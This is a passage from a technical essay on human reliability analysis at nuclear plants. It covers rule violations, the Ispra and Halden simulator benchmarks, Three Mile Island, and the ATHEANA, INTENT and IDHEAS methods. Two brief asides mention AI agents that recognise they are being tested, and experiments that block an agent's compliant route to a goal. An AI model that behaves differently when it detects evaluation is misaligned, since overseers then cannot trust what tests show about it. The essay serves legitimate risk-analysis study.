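The selection rules probably made it hard to find anything on motives. In a typical experiment of this kind, researchers give people a task and count their errors. The participants usually have nothing to gain by breaking a rule and little reason to care whether the task takes ten minutes longer. A larger search of the same literature would therefore turn up more about tired or distracted people than about people who break rules to finish work sooner.

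### Conditions that produce violations

Williams had looked at rule breaking directly twenty years before that review, in *Assessing the likelihood of violation behaviour*, a 1996 report for the University of Manchester. He brought together data on non-compliance from several unrelated fields of research and drew up a list of "violation producing conditions", the features of a task that lead people to break its rules. He also tried to estimate basic probabilities of non-compliance and the strength of some of the influences on them. He meant the result to be a first-stage assessment tool for workplaces, with much the same parts as HEART.

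Several of the influences have little to do with the causes of honest error. The likelihood of non-compliance appears to depend on how likely people think they are to be caught and how inconvenient compliance is, as Williams says one would expect. He found strong evidence that the example of another person, whom he calls a "model", influences behaviour to a predictable extent. The presence of a group, a person's status and apparent authority also systematically affect what others do, "for better or worse". He noted that men and women differ in how far they comply with instructions and rules.

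The findings about other people suggest that violations should not be treated as independent events. If one respected technician starts skipping a check, several colleagues may follow, and the crew's violation rate can rise even if the equipment, procedure and schedule stay the same.

Williams called the investigation preliminary and "necessarily-brief". He concluded that it might well be possible to quantify these influences "in due course", and used the same phrase about a formal technique for industry.

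There is little sign that such a technique came into general use. Bell and Holroyd found 72 tools and acronyms related to human reliability, examined 35 in detail and judged 17 potentially useful to the regulator. None of the 35 is a violation technique by Williams. In 2016, Bell and Williams listed an updated HEART and a new manual as their next steps, and did not mention a version for rule breaking. A less well-known technique may still exist.

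*Bending rules II*, a manual on why people fail to follow procedures, recommends closer supervision, finding the reasons behind existing violations, and checking whether working conditions would make violations easy even if nobody is committing them yet. Safety managers can do all of this without knowing how often staff skip a check, but a risk assessment still needs a probability.

### Asking seven specialists instead

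A group at the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory had already tried to supply such numbers. *INTENT* (Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, 1992) set out to estimate "errors of intention", in which the fault lies in the decision rather than its execution. These include deliberate departures from procedure, but also honest misdiagnosis and poor judgement under heavy workload.

Gertman and colleagues first searched a database of nuclear error rates and found no errors of this type. They then went through more than 250 incident reports that plants filed between 1985 and 1990. These included examples, such as staff who broke procedure and rewired a circuit breaker. But incident reports don't record how many opportunities people had to make such errors. Gertman and colleagues also point out that people tend not to notice or report wrong actions that don't lead to an incident.

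In the absence of counts, seven human factors specialists estimated the probability of twenty errors of intention, once for the best conceivable working conditions and once for the worst. These are the ones closest to rule breaking:

| Behaviour | Best conditions | Worst conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Circumventing a procedure when the result could be catastrophic | 0.00006 | 0.075 |
| Circumventing a procedure when the result would be minor | 0.00033 | 0.086 |
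| Violating a procedure and reconfiguring equipment | 0.00055 | 0.083 |
| Violating a procedure and using one's own formulas | 0.0016 | 0.047 |
| Quality checkers tolerating a discrepancy | 0.0012 | 0.12 |

The ranges are very wide, and in the top row the worst case is 1,250 times the best. The seven specialists also seem to have thought that danger deters people mainly at well-run plants, which may be right but is only their opinion. In the best conditions, they judged circumvention less than a fifth as likely when a catastrophe was possible as when the consequence would be minor. In the worst conditions, the severity of the consequence made almost no difference to their estimates.

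An analyst finds a value inside the range by rating eleven conditions at the plant from 1 to 5 and combining the ratings using weights that the specialists also supplied. Gertman and colleagues apply the method to an invented plant with a weak safety culture and a history of operating outside procedures, and estimate a probability of 0.011 that staff there would use their own formulas instead of the official ones.

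The specialists were estimating deliberate acts, but they gave most of the weight to the same conditions they would have used for honest mistakes. If all eleven conditions counted equally, each would have about 9% of the weight. Across the twenty errors, motivation gets between 6% and 9%, and training gets between 9% and 12%. Even for circumventing a procedure with potentially catastrophic results, training gets 12% and motivation gets 7%.

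Gertman and colleagues advise using INTENT's values "judiciously" until field data can replace them, and only for crews already in a situation that invites such an error. They believe such situations are infrequent. An earlier rule of thumb, proposed by Ujita in 1987, was cruder. It put every error of intention at a tenth of the rate for errors of commission, which it put at a tenth of the rate for omissions. INTENT gives different acts different probabilities, but by 2009 Bell and Holroyd could find little evidence that anyone used it.

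### Whether an incentive acts like a disturbance

According to French, of Manchester Business School, early human reliability analysis treated people like any other component of a system. A multiplier makes sense for a component because bad conditions interfere with what it is supposed to do. A pump fails more often when it runs too hot, and an operator picks the wrong switch more often when the labels are bad.

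HEART treats an incentive as one more disturbance of a person who is trying to comply. But the crew that takes the dangerous shortcut has chosen a different procedure and may carry it out perfectly. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the psychologist James Reason similarly describes the deliberate deviations at Chernobyl as consistent with what the operators were trying to achieve.

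This affects the arithmetic as well as the description. Suppose that a crew chooses the shortcut on a share q of occasions, and on the rest makes honest errors with probability h. The total is then:

P(failure) = q + (1 − q) × h

This has the same form as THERP's formula for dependence. If the crew takes the shortcut 5% of the time, an invented figure, the results for three of HEART's task types are:

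| Task type | Honest errors | Total failures | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.02 | 0.069 | 3.5 |
| F | 0.003 | 0.053 | 18 |
| G | 0.0004 | 0.050 | 126 |

No single multiplier fits all three rows. HEART's value of 2 is too low in each, and the gap is largest for the best crews. If better training and more practice turn a type E task into type G, honest errors become fifty times rarer. The formula then makes the effect of the incentive fifty times smaller too, although the crew still gets home early by taking the shortcut. Experienced people may even take the shortcut more often, because they know which steps usually don't matter.

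One could reply that a multiplier is only a summary of data and does not have to describe anyone's psychology. Among a large number of workers with the same incentive, some will give in and others won't, and the share who do may rise fairly smoothly as the incentive grows. Williams's evidence on models and authority gives this some support, since he found effects that were predictable across groups. (The section on shunters, offshore crews and pilots looks at how often people make such choices.)

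This is a good argument for measuring q, but not for calculating it from the honest error rate. Williams seems to have recognized this in 1996, because he looked for basic probabilities of non-compliance instead of reusing HEART's nominal values. A method that applied violation producing conditions to a separate base rate would avoid the problem in the table.

HEART extended to rule breaking would still have trouble with detection. HEART gives a multiplier of 3 to a lack of independent checking, because without a check nobody is there to catch honest errors. But a crew also takes checks into account when deciding whether to break a rule. If inspectors always come on Tuesdays, honest errors will be about as common on Tuesday as on Wednesday, while the crew may save its shortcuts for Wednesday. As with sabotage, a violation rate based on past counts would hold only until the inspectors changed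 their timetable and the crew found out.

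## Tests of the predictions with control-room crews in simulators

In the 1980s, European researchers tested whether analysts who study the same task arrive at roughly the same human error probability, as they should. The teams in this benchmark exercise, usually called the Ispra study, disagreed considerably. Boring and Joe (2014) describe in *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis* how the organisers left the teams less to decide with each round.

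At first each team chose which human failures to analyse and then estimated their probabilities. The teams chose different failures, which made their results difficult to compare. The organisers then defined the failures explicitly, but the probabilities still varied a lot, largely because the teams split the same failure into different tasks. Some teams split it more finely and got lower probabilities. In the last round the organisers also fixed the list of tasks and had everyone use the same event tree.

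Splitting an event into parts can lower its estimated probability. Suppose one team treats a crew's failure to restore cooling as a single event with a probability of 0.01. Another team reasons that the operator has to forget a step (0.01), the supervisor has to miss the omission (0.1) and the crew has to ignore an alarm (0.1), and multiplies these to get 0.0001. The second estimate is a hundred times lower only because it ignores the dependence between the people involved. Boring and Joe report the same fault in the finer Ispra analyses, which produced unrealistically low figures.

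By the last round, the organisers were making many of the judgements they had set out to compare, so any agreement at that point would be weak evidence that two analysts working alone would agree. In 2006, the NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* still listed inconsistency among practitioners and differing assumptions between methods as frequent criticisms of the field.

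### Fourteen crews at Halden

The Ispra teams compared their answers only with each other, so nobody could tell which team was right. A later project compared predictions with what licensed operators did in simulated accidents. Boring, Forester and colleagues call this the main difference from earlier benchmarks. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) gives the overall results.

Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions, using methods that included HEART, SPAR-H and several relatives of THERP. The operators were 14 crews from a single plant, who travelled to a full-scale reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. Each crew ran an easy and a hard version of two accidents:

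- **Steam generator tube rupture.** Water from the reactor leaks into the steam system through a broken tube. The crew has to find the damaged steam generator, isolate it, and cool and depressurise the reactor. In the hard version, the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak were missing.
- **Loss of feedwater.** The steam generators lose their water supply and begin to boil dry. The crew eventually has to start "bleed and feed", which means letting hot water out of the reactor through relief valves while pumping in cold water. In the hard version, two of the three gauges that should have told the crew when to start gave false readings.

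Because of simulator problems, the researchers could analyse only ten of the crews for the loss of feedwater.

The teams made their predictions without seeing how the crews had performed. They could not visit the plant, so they worked from an information package and could send in questions, and every team received the answers. For each action, they submitted a human error probability, the conditions they expected to matter most, and an account of how crews would get into difficulty. The Halden staff analysed the crews' performance without knowing the predictions, and the group that compared the predictions with the results reviewed the predictions before it saw any crew results.

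However, before predicting the feedwater results, the teams had attended a workshop on the first tube rupture results, so they already knew something about how these crews worked.

### What the crews found difficult

Bye, Lois and colleagues, in *International HRA Empirical Study*, cover the tube rupture phase, which tested nine actions. The researchers ranked them by difficulty, taking into account near misses and visible struggles as well as failures:

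| Action | Crews that failed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a leaking relief valve when its indicator wrongly reads "closed" | 7 of 7 | Very difficult |
| Find and isolate the damaged steam generator (hard version) | 7 of 14 | Difficult |
| Depressurise the reactor (hard version) | 2 of 14 | Somewhat difficult |
| Depressurise the reactor (easy version) | 1 of 14 | Somewhat difficult |
| Find and isolate the damaged steam generator (easy version) | 1 of 14 | Easy to somewhat difficult |
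| Cool the reactor (easy version) | 1 of 14 | Easy to somewhat difficult |
| Cool the reactor (hard version) | 0 of 14 | Easy to somewhat difficult |
| Isolate a leaking relief valve when its indicator reads "open" | 0 of 7 | Easy |
| Stop the emergency water injection (easy version) | 0 of 14 | Very easy |

The two relief valve rows cover the same action with the same five-minute limit. Every crew dealt with the valve when the indicator was right, but none did when it was wrong. The groups were small, but a general error rate for "isolating a valve" would clearly be no use for predicting either group's result.

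Crews that "failed" had often just taken too long. Every crew eventually isolated the damaged steam generator, even in the hard version, and the time limit was based on what trainers expected rather than on when the plant would suffer damage. The NRC counts the one slow crew in the easy version as a failure in its detailed results but as a success in its summary. A different time limit would have produced different failure rates from the same recordings.

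### How close the predictions came

Taken together, the teams ranked the four hardest tube rupture actions correctly. They didn't distinguish clearly between the five easier ones, though the crews' results didn't separate all of those either. Individual teams did worse, and their probabilities were often in the wrong order.

The predicted probabilities varied widely, even after the NRC set aside the highest and lowest for each action. The rest typically differed by a factor of about a hundred for the tube rupture and a little over ten for the loss of feedwater. Some teams were much too optimistic about the hardest actions. Several of these teams correctly identified what would cause trouble but didn't raise the probability of failure enough to match. Others barely distinguished very easy actions from very difficult ones, giving them probabilities less than a factor of ten apart.

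No method's predictions were consistently too high or too low. The Halden results therefore don't support the assumption that any of the methods errs on the side of caution. Regulators sometimes make this assumption when they use a simple method for a first screening.

Analysts were better at describing how crews would go wrong than at estimating how often. Methods that asked for such descriptions often produced ones that matched what crews later did, but these methods did not reliably give better probabilities. An analyst may therefore correctly predict that a false gauge reading will mislead crews but have little idea whether it will mislead one crew in ten or seven in ten.

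The simulator results are also uncertain, especially for the easy actions. For the loss of feedwater, the NRC calculated a 90% range for each error probability using a standard Bayesian method that starts with very weak assumptions (a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5). Applying that method to the failure counts gives:

| Result | 90% range for the error probability |
|---|---|
| 0 failures in 10 crews | 0.0002 to 0.17 |
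| 7 failures in 10 crews | 0.44 to 0.88 |

The first result is compatible with predictions of both 0.001 and 0.1, so the study could hardly reveal a bad estimate for an easy action. It could do so for a hard action, where a prediction of 0.01 would plainly be wrong.

### The crews that recovered

In the hard version of the feedwater accident, seven of the ten crews failed to start bleed and feed before the steam generators were empty. The teams also had to predict whether a crew that had missed this point would start bleed and feed within the next 25 minutes, before the reactor core was damaged. Most teams used THERP's model of dependence, and the predicted failure probabilities tended to be higher for this second chance than for the first.

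All seven crews recovered, between four and 24 minutes after the generators ran dry. Seven crews is a small sample, and one had only a minute to spare. On the same Bayesian calculation, the true failure probability could still be as high as about 0.23. But THERP's formula for high dependence never gives less than 0.5, so an analyst who chose that level would have made an estimate that was much too high.

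The crews recovered because the situation changed. While the water level was falling, a false reading looked plausible. Once the generators were empty, the gauges showed flat lines at different levels, which made the fault much easier to notice. For some crews, a pump also tripped, which ended their distracting efforts to restore the normal water supply. THERP's rules for choosing a level of dependence mostly concern fixed features, such as whether the same people are doing both tasks. The NRC concluded that every method needed significant improvement in this area, and that analysts should track what new information the crew receives as the accident develops.

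### An average over crews who differ

Of the three crews that started bleed and feed in time, one did so because its reactor operator worked out that the gauges were wrong and persuaded the shift supervisor to act. This crew also happened to have more time because it had been slow to depressurise the steam generators. The other two succeeded more or less by accident. One started the emergency water injection when the procedures did not call for it, and the other depressurised the steam generators badly. Both actions raised the reactor pressure, and high pressure is a separate signal to start bleed and feed.

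A former shift supervisor rated each crew from 1 to 5. The crew that had diagnosed the gauges got a 1 because it waited too long after finding the fault, and the crew that started the injection early got a 4, although both were successes in the failure count.

Some differences between crews came from how people worked together. In one of the seven late crews, the operators suspected the gauges but the supervisor disagreed. In the hard tube rupture scenario, crews took just under six minutes on average to depressurise the reactor, ranging from about two minutes to more than 16. The slowest crew spent five minutes meeting about a faulty pump without mentioning the relief valve they could have used instead.

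A human error probability averages over all of this. When seven of 14 crews fail, it may be that every crew has a 50% chance of failing, or that half the crews would always fail and the other half never would. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but the chance that a randomly chosen crew fails twice under the same conditions is different:

P(same crew fails twice) = (average probability)² + variance between crews

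This gives 0.25 if all crews are alike and 0.5 if half of them always fail, assuming that no crew learns from the first attempt. Which case is true also affects what the plant should do. Better displays would help if all crews are alike, but retraining the failing crews might do more if half of them always fail.

We cannot tell from the Halden results which case is closer to the truth, because each crew ran each version only once. The recordings suggest that the crews did differ, since weaker crews tended to have worse leadership and coordination. THERP's lognormal range allows for differences between people in principle, but most methods estimate the probability for a single "representative" crew. The 0.5 is then an average over all the plant's crews and may not be right for any crew on duty.

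### Different analysts, same method

Only SPAR-H had two teams at Halden, so the study provided little evidence about how much a result depends on who applies the method. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) was smaller but addressed this directly. It compared predictions with crews' performance on an American plant's training simulator and had several teams apply each method, so differences between teams using the same method couldn't be due to the method alone.

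Analysts using the same method applied parts of it differently, which could lead to different results. The Halden study suggests possible reasons, since its teams understood the scenarios in different levels of detail, interpreted the same performance shaping factors more broadly or narrowly, and got little guidance from most methods on how strongly to rate each factor. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* also attributes much of the variation in the Halden analyses to the analysts' knowledge and experience. It puts the overall scatter of predictions and simulator results at close to three orders of magnitude.

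Ten analysts could follow the same detailed instructions and all arrive at the same wrong probability, so consistency would not be enough by itself. NEA's *Establishing the Appropriate Attributes in Current Human Reliability Assessment Techniques* (2015) treats consistency as a separate requirement from empirical validity, which is how well a method's numbers correlate with other data on human reliability.

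### A comparison with German plant records

Plant records avoid some of the problems of a simulator because they cover operators doing their ordinary jobs. In *Evaluation of Human Reliability on the Basis of Operational Experience*, Sträter (2000) analysed 165 events involving human error from a German database and compared the results with 79 items from THERP. He found that they agreed well overall, with some deviations that mattered for risk studies.

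This is encouraging for THERP, but event records, like the incident reports that Gertman and colleagues searched, usually don't include the number of opportunities for error. Sträter estimated the probabilities with a Rasch model, a statistical model best known from psychological testing, where it places people's ability and the difficulty of questions on one scale. The agreement therefore depends partly on whether that model suits plant errors.

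Data remain scarce. In *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, Levine (2025) tested new models with German operating experience and the American simulator study, but still describes a lack of validated models and data as a central difficulty.

### The critique and the reply

In *Human Reliability Analysis*, Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2009), a British group that included Simon French, criticise both the methods and how people use the results. They argue that designers, managers and regulators trust the models too much and forget that a plant can fail through behaviour nobody has modelled. A licensing decision based on an overall failure probability can then rest on false confidence.

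They give examples of behaviour that is hard to model. People may take less care when equipment becomes safer, and members of a team may each assume somebody else has done a check. They also mention the Société Générale trader whose trades cost the bank about €4.9 billion after its human checks failed to detect them. They do not distinguish this case from honest mistakes, although it is the one in which the checks had to catch deliberate conduct.

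The group saw more value in using human reliability analysis to find weaknesses in a design and rank them roughly. It also called for much more research comparing the methods, and doubted that following current good practice would solve the most serious problems.

The Halden study provided some of that research. Its final report, published five years later, contains the field's best defence, although the NRC did not write it as a reply. The NRC concluded that human reliability analysis can predict how crews respond to accidents but needs important improvements. It pointed out that many risk studies need only the relative sizes of the probabilities, which are easier to get right than exact values. It also began work with EPRI on a new method, IDHEAS, intended to reduce variation between analysts.

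This is a reasonable defence of using the methods to find weak points, a use the critics also favour. It is a weaker defence of the probabilities, because many teams also got the ranking wrong. Predictions that differ by a factor of a hundred would be little help to plant managers who need to know whether an error happens once in a hundred attempts or once in ten thousand.

Bye (2018), in *Informing HRA by Empirical Data*, raises the question of whether data could replace HRA methods. Counting failures in simulators looks impractical for rare errors because it takes so many runs. If the true probability of an error is 0.003, there is a 96% chance that 14 crews will all succeed. If it is 0.03, the chance is still 65%. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below 0.003 would take about 1,000 runs without a failure, and the whole Halden study had 48 runs.

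### What the simulator could not test

The Halden crews knew that researchers were watching them. There were two fixed cameras in the room, the supervisor and the reactor operator wore cameras on their heads, and every operator had a microphone. After each scenario the crew gave an interview. People may follow procedures more carefully under these conditions than on an ordinary night shift, or they may be less frightened because no real reactor is at risk. (The first of these problems returns with AI agents that recognise a test.)

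Other conditions probably worsened the crews' results. Each crew had only three people, fewer than in a real emergency, and used computer screens instead of their own plant's panels. The study covered only control-room work after an accident had begun. The NRC warns against applying its results directly to maintenance errors, so they do not test the earlier estimate for a valve left shut.

The study's main limit as evidence about deliberate failures is that no scenario gave a crew anything to gain by breaking a rule. Crews couldn't go home early by skipping a check, and they were under no pressure to keep a plant earning money. Some crews did depart from the procedures. Besides the one that started the emergency injection early, two crews planned to fine-tune the reactor pressure in a way that neither the procedure nor normal practice allowed. But these crews were trying to bring the reactor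 under control, and they worked in front of cameras with no reason to hide what they were doing. The study therefore provides failure rates only for operators who want the plant to be safe.

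## Three Mile Island, ATHEANA and situations in which the wrong action looks right

All seven Halden crews that faced a leaking relief valve while its indicator read "closed" failed to isolate it in time. Operators at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania faced much the same fault in a real accident on 28 March 1979. At about four in the morning, the plant lost its normal feedwater, the reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and the reactor began losing cooling water through it.

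Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes later and injected water at high pressure, which the reactor needed. A few minutes into the accident, the operators turned one pump off and cut back the flow from the other. The reactor kept losing more water than it gained, the water eventually fell below the top of the core, and about half of the core melted.

### Why cutting the flow looked right

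The operators relied mainly on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling circuit that normally holds water with steam above it. A high level there usually means that the circuit is full. But the stuck valve was at the top of the pressurizer, so water surged up towards the leak while steam formed in the rest of the circuit. The gauge correctly showed a high level in the tank while the reactor was running short of water.

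The operators had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill up completely, because the pressure is hard to control without the steam cushion. A high water level therefore alarmed them, and cutting back the injection was the obvious remedy. An indicator light also suggested that the relief valve had closed, although it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

The low reactor pressure and the hot pipe downstream of the relief valve were signs of a leak. But the valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, so a hot pipe was not unusual, and more than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes. The leak continued for more than two hours, until a supervisor arriving for the next shift suspected the valve and the crew closed a backup valve in the same line.

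No one could have predicted this from THERP's tables, which cover slips such as misreading a meter or choosing the wrong switch. The operators at Three Mile Island read the level correctly and worked the switches they meant to work. Once they believed the circuit was too full, the chance that they would cut the flow was close to 1. A second operator would have been a poor check on the first, since both had the same training and were looking at the same gauge.

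Risk studies of the time did not model operators stopping a working safety system. Cooper, Ramey-Smith and colleagues write in *A Technique for Human Error Analysis (ATHEANA)* that a commission reviewing the Reactor Safety Study had pointed this out six months before the accident. The commission listed five weaknesses in the study's treatment of people, including that it left out the possibility that operators might make an accident worse and the actions they might take to recover.

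### Fourteen safety systems bypassed

After the accident, every American plant changed its procedures, training and equipment. The new emergency procedures started from symptoms, such as falling pressure, so that a crew could respond before it knew what had gone wrong. But in *Philosophy of ATHEANA*, Bley, Kolaczkowski and colleagues cite a 1995 NRC study that found 14 events in 41 months in which staff had inappropriately bypassed or defeated engineered safety features, the systems that protect the reactor in an accident.

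Bley and colleagues call such bypasses intentional, which needs some care. The operators meant to switch the system off, but often did so "for the best of reasons", given what they believed about the plant. An operator like that has made a mistake and has not necessarily committed a violation. (The operators who switched off safety systems at Chernobyl are harder to classify, and have their own section.)

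It is also hard to turn the 14 events into a probability, because we don't know how many opportunities crews had to bypass a safety system. In *Request for Review and Comments*, an NRC memorandum on what appears to be an early version of the study, Hodges (1994) asked what fraction of those opportunities the events represented. About 110 reactors were running in the United States at the time, so there was roughly one event for every 27 years of reactor operation. If a crew had one opportunity a year, the probability per opportunity would be about 0.04, and with ten a year it would be 0.004.

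There may well have been many opportunities. Hodges quotes a warning in the draft that many safety systems have no automatic control of level or flow once they have started, so leaving them alone during a minor event can cause harm. A rule against ever touching them would therefore not work. The lack of automatic control also means that crews get regular practice at cutting back safety systems when that is correct.

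### Searching for unsafe acts and their contexts

The NRC sponsored ATHEANA largely to deal with errors of this kind. In 1996 the name stood for "A Technique for Human Error Analysis", but the developers later changed "Error" to "Event". The change fits their view that the root cause of an unsafe act (anything staff do or fail to do that leaves the plant less safe) need not be human.

ATHEANA's basic premise is that operators act logically on their understanding of the plant. Its developers use the term "error-forcing context" for a combination of plant conditions and weaknesses in displays, training or procedures that can mislead operators. They reviewed serious incidents and found four common features: the plant was behaving outside the expected range, the staff did not understand why, they did not recognise the evidence of the plant's real condition, and the prepared procedures did not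 help.

Bley and colleagues compare the operators to doctors, who diagnose most illnesses by matching symptoms to familiar patterns. This is fast and usually right, but patterns that work well in one part of the world can mislead a doctor in another. The pattern matching that causes the accident also lets operators work quickly on an ordinary day, so it would not be sensible to train them out of it.

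An ATHEANA analyst first looks for unsafe acts by taking each safety function in the risk model and asking how rational people might defeat it. For example, operators could bypass the system that automatically starts the safety equipment, or shut that system off too early. Equipment fails in the same ways whether a person or a broken part is responsible, so engineers' existing lists of failures can serve as a checklist. This partly answers the complaint that there are too many possible wrong actions to manage, because those actions lead to a much smaller number of equipment failures.

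The analyst then looks for contexts in which each act would seem reasonable. NRC's *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis* (2000) sets out this search in several steps:

1. Describe the accident in a base case, with reference to how operators expect it to unfold.
2. Look for weak points in what operators know and expect, including their informal rules as well as the written procedures.
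3. Search for versions of the accident that depart from the base case, such as a leak in an unusual place.
4. Add complicating factors, such as a failed gauge, and consider whether anyone would recover from the error.

Bley and colleagues compare this to a hazard and operability study in the chemical industry. In such a study, a team goes through a design and uses guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to ask what would happen if each part did not behave as intended.

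Cooper and colleagues tried an early version on an existing risk study of the Surry plant in Virginia, which had modelled only errors of omission. They chose an act in which operators stop the injection pumps because they wrongly believe the procedures' conditions for doing so have been met. A relief valve stuck open had made the pressurizer level misleading, and there were also poor working conditions and errors in handling information. They estimated that the act had a probability of 0.00075 and would lead to core damage about once in 67,000 years.

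This is much the same accident as Three Mile Island. The trial showed that the method could put a known kind of accident into a risk model, which is all Cooper and colleagues claimed when they called it a proof of concept. The trial is weaker evidence that analysts could have found the accident before it happened.

### Adding up the contexts

If an analyst divides all the circumstances of an accident into contexts that don't overlap, the probability of failure is:

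P(failure) = the sum over all contexts of P(context) × P(unsafe act, given that context)

Suppose a misleading indication appears in one accident in a hundred, and half the crews who see it stop the pumps. Otherwise, one crew in a thousand stops them.

| Context | P(context) | P(unsafe act, given the context) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading indication | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Everything else | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.00099 |
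| Total | 1 | | 0.00599 |

The total is about 0.006, and the misleading indication accounts for 83% of it despite being present only 1% of the time. An analyst who considered only the usual conditions would have reported 0.001. Training that halved the error rate in ordinary conditions would lower the total only to 0.0055, while a better gauge that halved the chance of a misleading indication would lower it to 0.0035.

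The arithmetic is also a reason for some caution about the evidence behind ATHEANA. Bley and colleagues report that every serious event they analysed involved an error-forcing context. In this example, investigators who looked only at failures would find a misleading indication in five out of six, even though half the crews who saw one did nothing wrong. Accident reviews leave out crews who faced an error-forcing context and coped, so they can show which contexts are dangerous but not how often crews fail in them.

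A simulator can count both groups. For the Halden crews whose valve indicator was wrong, the same Bayesian calculation as before puts the chance of failure probably above 0.77. That was a failure to act within five minutes, so it is not a direct estimate for stopping a pump. Bley and colleagues also report that training staff have seen operators "made to fail" in simulators by the right combination of plant conditions and expectations. (Some experimenters do something similar to AI agents by blocking the compliant route to a goal, as a later section describes.)

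### Where the numbers come from

Probabilities for contexts can often come from equipment records. Reer (2008), in *Review of advances in human reliability analysis of errors of commission*, gives an example from another method, Misdiagnosis Tree Analysis. A pressure transmitter drifts high at a rate of 0.00000033 per hour, staff test it every 18 months, and the analyst assumes that one such failure in ten affects several channels at once. A fault that appears at a random time will have been there for half the test interval on average, or about 6,570 hours. The probability that several channels are wrong when an accident begins is therefore:

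0.00000033 × 6,570 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0002

There are no comparable records for how operators respond. ATHEANA relies on expert elicitation, in which people who know the plant, such as operators and trainers, consider a description of the context and judge how likely a crew would be to take the unsafe act. The guide also suggests consulting HEART's figures. Reer reports a later proposal to give the experts reference cases with probabilities already assigned, so they could compare a new situation with these cases instead of estimating its probability without a reference point.

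Reer lists seven ATHEANA estimates from the 2000 guide and a Japanese trial. The context probabilities range from one in ten million to 1, but the probability of the unsafe act given the context is always either 0.1 or 0.5. Nearly all the variation between the estimates therefore comes from the equipment. Such rough values are easier to defend than they look because a probability can't exceed 1. An estimate of 0.5 can be too low by a factor of two at most, while an estimate of 0.001 could be too low by a factor of a hundred. When the context makes the unsafe act likely, errors in expert judgement can therefore lower the total by a smaller factor. The estimate can still be far too high if crews cope better than the experts expect.

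The estimates for stopping emergency injection after a leak, which is what the operators did at Three Mile Island, show how far the methods disagree. All but the fourth come from Reer's review:

| Source of the estimate | Probability of wrongly stopping injection |
|---|---|
| French risk studies, using simulator data and THERP | 0.000054 |
| Swiss pilot study, using THERP | 0.000064 |
| Misdiagnosis Tree Analysis | 0.00013 |
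| Trial by Cooper and colleagues | 0.00075 |
| ATHEANA guide, broken pipe or vessel | 0.01 |
| ATHEANA guide, safety valve stuck open on the pressurizer | 0.1 |

The highest figure is almost 2,000 times the lowest, partly because the studies cover different plants and leaks, and partly because only the first three estimates include recovery credit. Without that credit, the third estimate would be about 0.0065, fairly close to the fifth.

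A large recovery credit looks doubtful here. Misdiagnosis Tree Analysis gets its factor of 0.02 by multiplying a 0.2 chance that the procedures fail to correct the crew's misdiagnosis by a 0.1 chance that a technical adviser's separate check also fails. The crew at Three Mile Island had over two hours of contrary evidence before the leak stopped. ATHEANA assumes that a crew with the wrong picture of the plant may take a series of wrong actions despite cues it could not otherwise miss.

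### What INTENT and Reer's review add

INTENT divides the problem in much the same way, since its figures apply only once a crew is in a situation that invites an error. Besides the deliberate shortcuts described earlier, Gertman and colleagues include honest misjudgements that resemble the one at Three Mile Island:

| Error | Best conditions | Worst conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the symptoms but interpreting them wrongly | 0.0042 | 0.10 |
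| Reaching a wrong conclusion because of competing goals | 0.0089 | 0.17 |
| Mistaking one fault for another with similar symptoms | 0.013 | 0.18 |
| Dealing with the more minor of several faults | 0.0012 | 0.12 |

These figures belong in the right-hand factor of the context equation. Applying 0.1 to every accident would greatly overstate the risk, because crews are rarely in such a situation. Gertman and colleagues do not estimate how often such situations arise, so the left-hand factor has to come from another source.

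INTENT's weights for working conditions may also matter less than their detail suggests. In the worked example for staff who use their own formulas, Gertman and colleagues accidentally use the weights for a different error in their list. The correct weights change the plant's overall score from 257 to 263 but leave the probability at 0.011.

Reer examined five newer methods in depth and found weaknesses in how each assigns probabilities to specific contexts. Some rely on the user's direct guesses, and others take figures from THERP or HEART that may not apply to decisions. CREAM, one of the five, gives a basic probability of 0.2 for a "faulty diagnosis" and 0.01 for a "decision error". An analyst could reasonably put the events at Three Mile Island under either heading, and the choice would change the estimate by a factor of 20.

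He judged that the main progress had been conceptual, especially the idea of modelling several contexts for one act. After more than ten years of research, analysts still had no set of methods to choose from that were practical for an industrial risk study and would stand up to regulatory review. They had searched for errors of commission across whole plants, but nobody had yet used one of the newer methods to quantify them on that scale.

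### Current practice

The NRC's current methods belong to the IDHEAS family, short for Integrated Human Event Analysis System. IDHEAS-ECA, the version for assessing events and plant conditions, divides a task into detecting information, understanding it, deciding, acting, and coordinating between teams. The analyst rates conditions that affect each of these, such as how familiar the scenario is and how reliable the information is. The chance of a failure in thinking or action, Pc, is then combined with the chance of running out of time, Pt:

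HEP = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

The NRC has compiled data on human error from many kinds of work to support the basic figures in IDHEAS, with expert judgement where data are missing. This should make the conditional probability, the right-hand factor of the equation, less of a guess than it was in ATHEANA. But the analyst can rate the information as misleading only after thinking of a scenario in which it misleads, so IDHEAS still needs a good search for contexts.

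### When the search misses something

One objection to ATHEANA is that no analyst can list every context. Reer shows how much this can matter with an example from the 2000 guide. In the example, operators wrongly reduce or shut off the water supply to the steam generators. The analysts found one strong context, a worry about overcooling combined with the failure of several level gauges, and gave it a probability of one in ten million. They put the probability of the wrong action in that context at 0.5, so the total came to one in twenty million.

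That figure treats the error as negligible in 99.99999% of cases. Reer finds this hard to defend, since operators at the Trojan and Davis-Besse plants had degraded the same kind of cooling while the level instruments were available. If crews made the error once in a million times under ordinary conditions, the true probability would be about twenty times the estimate. The analysts had identified a context that made the error likely but left out all other conditions, the opposite of the mistake ATHEANA was meant to correct.

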